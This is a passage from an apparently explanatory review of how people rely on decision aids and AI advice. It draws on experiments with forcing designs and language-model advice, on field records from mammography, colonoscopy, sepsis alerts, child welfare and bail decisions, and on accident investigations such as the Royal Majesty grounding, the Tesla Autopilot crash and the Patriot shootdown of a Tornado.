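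Someone who always accepted the aid's suggestion would have been right 75% of the time, far more often than participants in any group. Participants who saw suggestions immediately made about 44 errors per 100 pictures, roughly 23 where the aid was wrong and 21 where it was right. Reducing over-reliance could not have prevented those 21 errors, because they came from not following correct suggestions. People working without the aid were right on 49% of the pictures it got wrong, so participants could also have gained a lot by better distinguishing correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

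People found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they corrected fewer of the aid's errors. When the aid was wrong, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose with forcing from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

A later design has users examine their own reasoning. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, tested it with 402 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. In one group, people made a prediction, listed the features it was based on and rated their confidence. A program then used a statistical model to look for gaps and conflicts in their argument. For example, it might prompt them to say how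 their confidence would change if they also considered the age of the house, then show how the model's confidence would change and what past sales suggested. It never showed them the model's prediction. Another group was instead shown that prediction with an explanation and a confidence score.

When the model was wrong, people whose reasoning the program questioned agreed with it 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw its predictions. But when the model was right, the questioned group disagreed with it 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The model was right for 80% of the houses, so in every 100 houses the questioning prevented at most 2.5 errors and introduced about six. People who saw the predictions were reliably more accurate than people with no help, but people who were questioned were not.

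Tian and colleagues describe the lower agreement with wrong predictions as a reduction in over-reliance, but people who never saw a prediction could not follow it, which explains some of the drop. People rated the mental demand of the questioning at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for plain predictions, and 75 of the 102 who gave a valid answer said they would have preferred plain predictions. The questioning seemed to help people who called themselves very familiar with AI, who did poorly without it, but there were only 93 such people in the whole experiment, and this was one of many subgroup comparisons.

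### Knowing one's own limits

To decide when to accept advice, a user also has to know when to doubt her own answer. Suppose she is right in 70% of cases and her aid in 80%. She feels sure in half of the cases and is right in 95% of those, but she is right in only 45% of the others. If the aid is equally accurate in both halves, she can keep her own answer when she feels sure, accept the aid's when she does not, and be right 87.5% of the time. If she felt sure in every case and always kept her own answer, she would be right only 70% of the time.

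Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to improve this kind of self-knowledge. In their first study, people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI program's help. Those whose confidence didn't match their accuracy made more errors in using the program. The second study tested three exercises without AI. People thought about why the opposite answer might be true, treated their prediction as a bet, or received feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Considering the opposite and receiving feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but people found considering the opposite more demanding and liked it less.

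In the third study, people whose self-confidence the researchers had calibrated made better decisions with AI advice. They rejected less correct advice but accepted as much wrong advice as before. This would make sense if they had mainly been overconfident. Learning that they were less accurate than they thought would give them a reason to reject less advice, but it wouldn't help them tell which advice was wrong.

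*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), a study at Delft University of Technology, examined people's opinion of their overall skill rather than their confidence in each answer. In the study, 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice. Those who did badly but thought they had done well relied on the advice less than others. A tutorial then showed people the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Their estimates of their own performance became more accurate, and those who had overestimated themselves used the advice more appropriately.

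The tutorial had the opposite effect on people who had underestimated themselves. After learning that they were better than they had thought, they used the advice less appropriately and got more questions wrong. He and colleagues suggest that learning this made them feel superior to the aid. When the aid is more accurate than the person, underestimating oneself can help because it leads to deference, though for the wrong reason. Correcting that underestimate without also giving people an accurate view of the aid can make their decisions worse. For participants as a whole, the tutorial did not reliably improve reliance or accuracy, and explanations of the AI's logic brought no clear benefit either.

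The volunteers in the 2024 face matching experiment rejected good advice even though they underestimated their own skill, so overestimating one's skill cannot be the only reason people reject it.

### Advice from language models

Language models usually write fluently, whether their advice is right or wrong. Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people more careful with such advice. Their 400 participants answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they received advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and could answer again. On the law school questions, the researchers made the advice wrong half the time.

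One group saw a reminder to verify the information under every piece of advice. Another saw red or pink highlighting on the words that the model had been less likely to produce. A third received advice that gave the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers the law school questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
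|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder improved both figures. The combined improvement just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), but the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The reminder also did not reliably improve discrimination on the jars. It was the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so it could help only by prompting people to check. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

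The highlighting probably failed because it marked uncertainty about which word to use rather than about whether the statement was true. A model may divide probability among several suitable words in a true statement, yet assign high probability to every word of a false one. Participants did not know how the program chose the words to highlight, and they rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

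Leaving out the answer made people reject more wrong advice, but it also seemed to make them reject more right advice. Taken at face value, the figures in the table imply that this does more harm than good once the model is right in more than about 70% of disagreements, even if everyone who rejects wrong advice already has the right answer. The experiment therefore favours any measure that makes people more sceptical, because half of its advice was wrong.

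People answered 36% of the law school questions correctly before seeing the advice and 46% afterwards. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have been right on 62%. Their confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice than when they made the right one, so it was a poor guide to whether they had made a mistake.

A language model can also express doubt in words. The puzzle experiment used phrases equivalent to "the system is slightly confident", and people clearly acted on them. But such phrases are vague. Fregosi and colleagues note that one earlier study treated 75% confidence as high and another as medium. Tatasciore and colleagues avoided this problem by telling students what percentage each phrase stood for. Users of a language model rarely have such definitions, so they cannot know whether "probably" means 60% or 95%. Even when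 both have a fixed meaning, words are not clearly better than numbers, since people did about equally well with either in the dot experiments.

A model can decline to answer instead of expressing doubt, and how often it does so affects how much a user should trust its answers. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One answers 18 of the other 30 wrongly and declines the rest, so about 80% of its answers are right. The other answers three wrongly and declines 27, so about 96% of its answers are right.

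The two models can answer equally many questions correctly, but an answer from the second is far more likely to be correct. Someone who switches from the second to the first and relies on its answers just as much will accept many more wrong ones, without any warning in the wording.

### Training and whether it lasts

Training can expose users to an aid's errors or teach them how to check its answers. In the space capsule experiments described earlier, people who had never seen the aid fail checked it less than those who had. Seeing failures probably affects calibration more than discrimination, because it reminds users that the aid can be wrong but doesn't show them which answers to doubt. Training can also target discrimination. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which people received a brief lesson on how a program's accuracy can differ between kinds of data.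 The lesson made them rely on the program less when cases were unlike those it had learned from.

People may not keep a good habit once a program stops enforcing it. Tian and colleagues' participants judged ten houses with the program that questioned their reasoning, then five more alone. Their accuracy did not improve reliably more than that of the other groups. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors beforehand. If the same is true of decision aids, designers will need to keep the prompts in place despite the effort and irritation they cause.

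Little is known about how long these effects last. Typical sessions took about ten minutes in Bo and colleagues' experiment, 15 in Buçinca and colleagues' and 25 in Tian and colleagues', and none of these experiments tested people again days or weeks later. There is reason to expect some effects to fade. Suppose training with many errors leaves a user believing that her aid is right 80% of the time, when it is right 98% of the time. If she moves her estimate a fiftieth of the way towards each new outcome, as in the earlier example, the gap between her estimate and the aid's true accuracy will shrink by half after about 34 cases and by nine tenths after about 114.

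She would be right to become less suspicious, because the training made her underrate the aid. This becomes harmful if she stops checking even the difficult cases, where errors are still common. Knowledge of which cases are difficult should last longer than general suspicion, because a run of right answers on easy cases does not contradict it. Users may still need occasional practice on known errors, because a very reliable aid will give them few chances to use what they have learned.

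## Records of aids in daily use and surveys of their users

A half-hour experiment cannot show how people use an aid after months of working with it, or when a mistake could kill someone. Records from hospitals, courts and government offices cover experienced staff, real consequences and sometimes years of use. But most of these records come from ordinary work, where nobody controlled the conditions. A hospital that buys new software may take on more patients in the same month, so a later change in its results may have nothing to do with the software.

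Records also tend to leave out what would have happened if the user had decided differently. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and a judge releases 80 and keeps the other 20 in jail. Eight of the 80 (10%) miss a court date or commit a new offence. If ten of the jailed 20 would have done the same, the judge was good at spotting the algorithm's mistakes, but if only two would have, she did no better than chance. The court's records are the same in either case, because nobody can find out what the jailed defendants would have done.

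### Two generations of software for mammograms

Around 2000, American radiologists began using computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found about 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it, and their false alarm rates were nearly the same. Radiologists who had worked both ways found a smaller share of cancers when they had the software. The clinics and patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for, but a large benefit would have been hard to miss in this many records.

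Newer programs, which learn from large collections of past mammograms, have done better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI program marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the trial.

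| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| All known cancers, per 1,000 women | 7.95 | 6.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, and AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

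The trial partly solves the problem of missing outcomes, because the researchers kept counting cancers among women whom the radiologists had cleared. Doctors call a cancer that appears before the next screening an interval cancer, and screening has often missed it. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty range is from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

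The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is harder to interpret. Since the researchers formed the groups at random, both should have contained about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found about 1.2 more per 1,000 women in the AI group. The standard group probably had a similar number still undetected at the end of the follow-up. Some would have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Finding either kind early raises the measured sensitivity.

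A panel paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that finding the extra cancers was a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is plausible, since such cancers are often worth treating early, but only longer follow-up can show how many would have become dangerous. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

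Comparing Lehman's study with the Swedish trial does not show that radiologists have learned to use software better. The Swedish program was more modern, and it also took over part of the decision by determining how many people read each image. Because the trial tested the whole arrangement, it cannot show how well radiologists judged the program's individual marks.

Smaller reading experiments suggest that radiologists sometimes judge AI suggestions badly. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI program. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. In another experiment, ten British screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers on their own, but only 39%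 when they used an AI program that had failed to mark those cancers.

These results are compatible with the Swedish trial, because an aid can improve screening overall while making radiologists worse at finding the cancers it misses. If a program fails to flag 10% of cancers, and this lowers radiologists' detection of those cancers by 32 percentage points, overall detection falls by 3.2 points. But a four-point improvement in detecting the other 90% would raise overall detection by 3.6 points.

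### A poor aid in hundreds of hospitals

People can use an aid daily for years without discovering how unreliable it is. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

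These figures imply that about 7% of the stays involved sepsis. An alert raised that probability to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to a little over 5%. Staff could see that most alerts were false, but this alone did not prove the program was bad, because false alarms are common whenever a condition is rare. Trusting the absence of an alert was more dangerous, and nobody could judge its reliability from a handful of patients. A doctor who assumed that patients without an alert did not have sepsis would have been right about 95% of the time, but without the program she could have assumed the same of every patient and been right 93% of the time.

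### Do doctors lose skill by using AI?

A user who leaves part of a task to an aid may become worse at doing it alone. Studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, are among the few direct tests of this in practice. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

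In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

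Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to such software may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Others have proposed different explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the clinics' workload had risen from 795 examinations to 1,382, counting those done with and without AI. This was mainly because Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas, and the new patients might have had fewer. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

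Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose their skill in three months. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations, although a moderate change could go unnoticed with so few cases. The detection rate fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly good luck.

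On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than on days without it but less than before the clinics had it. This result does not settle the question. The doctors may have become worse at the task, and the software only partly made up for this. Or the heavier workload and the different patients may have lowered the detection rate on all days, and the software raised it a little on the days it was on.

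In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across. The table compares their results with the Polish ones. Its last column covers days without the software in Poland and the period after its removal in Norway.

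| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group was reliably worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the results are precise enough that a lasting drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely. The apparent improvement among inexperienced doctors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as age. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last period, so the trial provides weaker evidence about them.

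Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so they may have been waiting for a marker that did not appear, whereas the Norwegian doctors had time to return to their old habits. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the examination when software reliably does one part. They consider this safe only if hospitals make sure doctors can still manage when the software is missing or wrong.

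In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses. The Norwegian results make lasting skill loss a less likely explanation of the Polish drop than temporary inattention or the busier clinics. Neither study can measure skill directly, because nobody knows how many growths the doctors missed.

Even a temporary effect would distort trials of AI. If the Polish clinics had looked only at the period after the software arrived, they would have concluded that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But detection with the software was about three percentage points lower than it had been before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues warn that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way, because doctors who use the software on some days may do worse than usual on days without it.

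### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether experienced staff would correct an aid's errors in real decisions. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which estimates from the family's official records how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home or receive another report about the family. If the risk of removal is high enough, the system labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wants to drop the case needs a supervisor's approval.

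For some time, the program received zeros in place of certain facts about the families, which made some scores wrong. Most were still close to the correct values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and decided in 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the mix of reports they chose changed. Among reports that met the standard for mandatory investigation under the researchers' recalculated scores, the share that workers investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

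Workers also often overrode scores that were too low. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of reports whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Their concern seems justified, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received county services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range.

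They did less well when the fault exaggerated the risk. They declined to investigate 43% of reports that the system had wrongly labelled mandatory, but also 34% of all reports with that label, right or wrong. They therefore rejected the wrong labels only somewhat more often than the right ones. (Some of their rejections of correctly calculated labels may have been sensible, for instance because someone had recently investigated the same family.)

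The workers could correct for the fault without knowing about it. They had heard the call, which the score did not take into account, and they could look up the family's history in the county's database, which still held the correct information. A worker who read there that the authorities had investigated a family several times would have worried about the new report even if the program had counted those investigations as zero. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed, so they were used to interpreting these records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

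The workers' corrections may look better than they were. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw. If the displayed score didn't affect these decisions, it is hard to see why the share rose by 13 percentage points when the tool was introduced. Possibly, the fault did not affect families at random. Replacing facts with zeros lowers a score most for families with a long history, which is hard to overlook. Workers might have investigated these families more often than others even with correct scores.

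The fault was also unusually easy to correct, because the missing facts were a few clicks away. Even with perfect data, a program can misjudge a family when the records contain no sign of what is about to happen, and workers who read the same records would probably make the same mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged decisions mainly by how well they agreed with the recalculated score, so their results provide little evidence about errors that remained in that score.

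The display may also have helped, because it showed the score without an explanation or any of the facts behind it. If it had shown those facts, including the false zeros, workers might have discovered the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that they might also have trusted the display and stopped consulting the database.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges also have information about a case that their algorithm lacks, but most seem to use it badly. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial, and recommends release or detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large East Coast city who often overrode these recommendations.

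A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about which defendants are risky or because she wants to release more or fewer people overall. Only overrides made for the first reason test her ability to predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. In signal detection theory, this separates the judge's sensitivity from her response criterion.

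To make the comparison, they had to estimate how the defendants whom judges had jailed would have behaved. They could do so because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. An example with invented figures shows how the method works:

1. A judge releases 70% of all defendants, and 17% of those she releases commit misconduct. The algorithm would reach the same release rate by releasing everyone below a certain risk score.
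2. Other judges have released 80%, 88% and 96% of the defendants below that score, with misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 14% among those they released. The rate rises with leniency because lenient judges also release people whom strict judges consider dangerous.
3. If this trend continues, a judge who released everyone below that score would see a rate of 14.5%. This is the estimate for the algorithm, and the first judge did 2.5 percentage points worse.

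The estimate is less reliable the further the trend has to be extended. It is fairly safe if some judges release nearly everyone below the score, but much less so if even the most lenient judges jail a third of these defendants. Angelova and colleagues obtained similar results when they extended the trend in different ways, and when they assumed only upper and lower limits for defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed.

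On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% did better, so a person and an algorithm together can outperform the algorithm alone in a real court.

The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. Both facts weaken the objection that judges may care about something other than the average misconduct rate, such as preventing violence.

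The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although that case provided no information about those defendants. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups' backgrounds were otherwise similar, so it would be hard for a court to identify the better judges in advance.

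The difference between the judges and the call workers probably comes more from the aids than from the people. The judges' algorithm had no known fault, so they had to find errors in a program that was working normally, whereas the call workers had to notice that facts they could look up were missing. Angelova and colleagues also set a harder test, because they compared decisions with what defendants actually did rather than with a corrected score.

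Judges may also follow or ignore an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that gave bail judges explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the change affected decisions even where the algorithm's prediction of risk stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. One plausible consequence is blame, since a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime.

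Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. They soon went back to their earlier practice, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Volunteers in an experiment don't have to worry about voters or newspapers, so they may use an aid quite differently from officials who do.

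### What trust questionnaires measure

Records show what people did with an aid but seldom why, so researchers also survey users. Many use a questionnaire that was developed from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Users rate how far they agree with twelve statements, such as that the system is dependable or that they are wary of it.

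Earlier questionnaires were based on theories about trust, and Jian and colleagues wanted one based on evidence about what people mean by the word. They began with a long list of words from dictionaries and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics added words and removed those unrelated to trust. Another 120 students rated how closely each of the remaining 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Finally, people compared the words in pairs, and the researchers sorted them into groups of related words and based the twelve statements on those groups.

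The ratings for trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues concluded that a single scale could cover both. This is convincing as a finding about words, but a single score cannot show that a user distrusts an aid's alarms and yet trusts it when it is silent.

None of these stages required anyone to use an automated system. The questionnaire therefore measures what people ordinarily mean when they say they trust a machine, and researchers must test separately whether the answers predict behaviour. The answers often predict it only weakly, as with the airport screeners and Schuler's students described earlier.

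Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review studies that measured how people used right and wrong AI advice. They give two reasons why measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring use. People may trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them, and they may have to rely on one they do not trust. For example, a judge who must explain every override to a supervisor may follow an algorithm she distrusts.

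For their review, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies from 729 search results, all with objective measures of whether reliance was appropriate. Twenty of the studies tested novices, and only two included people with experience of the subject or of AI. This is a reason to value field records despite their gaps, since they cover the people whose reliance has the greatest consequences.

### Surveys of people who use AI at work

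Surveys can reach users whose work leaves no convenient record, such as people who write reports with a language model. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used such tools at work at least once a week what they had used them for. They gave 936 examples and reported how much critical thinking, including checking the AI's output, each had involved. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability.

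This pattern could reflect complacency or good judgment, since a good user would also check less where she had reason to expect fewer errors, such as in routine emails. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to know how often the AI was wrong, but they had no independent check of its answers. Task difficulty may also explain part of the link, because people probably expect an AI to succeed at easy tasks and think less hard about those tasks with or without its help.

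People's descriptions of how they check an aid are also uncertain evidence. In a survey, the students in Skitka's flight simulations would have seemed suspicious of their aid, but they followed most of its wrong instructions.

Angelova and colleagues avoided some of these problems by surveying judges whose decisions they had already analysed. They asked the judges how much various factors mattered when they set bail, the money a defendant must pay to be released. The better and worse judges gave similar answers about information that the algorithm also used, and court records confirmed that they used it in similar ways. But the worse judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The survey cannot prove that these priorities caused the difference in results, but courts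 could test this, for example by training judges to consider defendants' finances and checking whether their overrides improve.

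## What accident investigations show

Court and hospital records cover thousands of decisions, but they rarely show how someone came to trust or ignore an aid in a particular case. Accident investigators can spend months on one case, using data recorders, wreckage, interviews and sometimes simulators. In some of the cases below, the machine steered a ship or a car rather than only giving advice, but the person in charge still had to judge when to step in.

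### A lost satellite signal

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and does not correct for wind or current. The ship drifted sideways at about half a nautical mile an hour, and the next night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles off course. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

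According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship's GPS receiver signaled its switch to dead reckoning by chirping for one second and displaying the small letters "SOL" and "DR" for the rest of the voyage. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, and the map on the console still showed the ship on its planned route.

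The officers had two routine checks on the GPS, but neither was independent of it. Every hour they marked the ship's position on a paper chart, using figures from the GPS itself. The autopilot also had an alarm that would sound if the GPS position differed from its own estimate by more than 200 metres. The autopilot made that estimate by dead reckoning. Once the cable was loose, the GPS also used dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading instruments, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly.

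The crew had more than 33 hours to notice the error. A second receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land, would have revealed it. A depth alarm could have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar and assumed it marked the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy that happened to appear at the expected time. The second officer, who took over from him, did not see the next buoy but told the captain he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights to him, and later blue and white water ahead, but he took no action.

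The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training by the cruise line, faults in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. It suggested that after three and a half years of reliable service from the GPS, the officers may have thought they no longer needed a second source. Earlier episodes of bad GPS data had also misled them, because the map had usually jumped about and the alarm had sounded. This gave them some reason to expect an alarm whenever the data were bad, but only for the kinds of failure they had already seen.

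### A fault the driver knew about

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X hit a barrier on a highway in Mountain View, California, at 71 mph, killing its driver. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. Autopilot steered into the paved triangle between the driver's lane and an exit lane 5.9 seconds before the crash, without any alert. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead, so it began accelerating towards the speed the driver had set. The collision warning did not sound, because Tesla had not designed it to detect this kind of barrier.

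The weather was clear, and the driver could have seen the lane markings, some traffic cones and the barrier. He did not brake or steer. A game was open on his phone, and the NTSB concluded that it had most likely distracted him.

The driver already knew that Autopilot made this mistake. Four days earlier he had told a friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's data showed two similar incidents in the previous month, apparently at the same place, and each time he had steered back within two seconds. He could predict where the aid would fail, and the 5.9 seconds he had would have been enough to correct it if he had been watching the road.

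Autopilot checked whether the driver was paying attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. In these driving conditions, it would first alert him after detecting no such force for three minutes. The NTSB considered this an ineffective measure of attention and listed it as a contributing factor. Even a perfect measure would have helped little with a three-minute delay, because the fatal error took six seconds.

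The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. In findings from March 2026, quoted by Collision Repair Mag, the board concluded that overreliance on the automation had probably led the San Antonio driver to become distracted by the car's navigation system. Ford's driver monitoring had not dealt effectively with such distraction.

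### A false alarm and one minute to decide

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's screen had shown the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

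The Patriot crew tried to check the alarm by sending the aircraft an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. But the Patriot's computer had already classified the aircraft as a missile partly because of the lack of a reply. The crew's check therefore added little evidence, although it must have seemed to confirm the alarm.

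Other information could have helped the crew more. The battery had not received the codes for a second kind of identification signal, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but waiting could have killed them if it had been a real missile.

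The right decision depended heavily on the base rate. To use invented figures, if there were 10,000 friendly flights for every enemy anti-radiation missile, and the computer recognised every such missile but also mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for one, ten of every 11 alarms would be false. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, argued that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. This is a good reason not to fire at aircraft, but the crew's screen showed a missile, so they also needed to know how often the computer confused the two.

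The inquiry concluded that the computer's criteria were much too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. This crew had followed the rules of engagement. Describing the shootdown simply as misuse by the crew would therefore be unfair, since their superiors had taught them to rely on the aid and sent them into action without much of what they needed to check it. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a similar error in the same campaign, when a Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing its pilot.

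### A correct warning switched off

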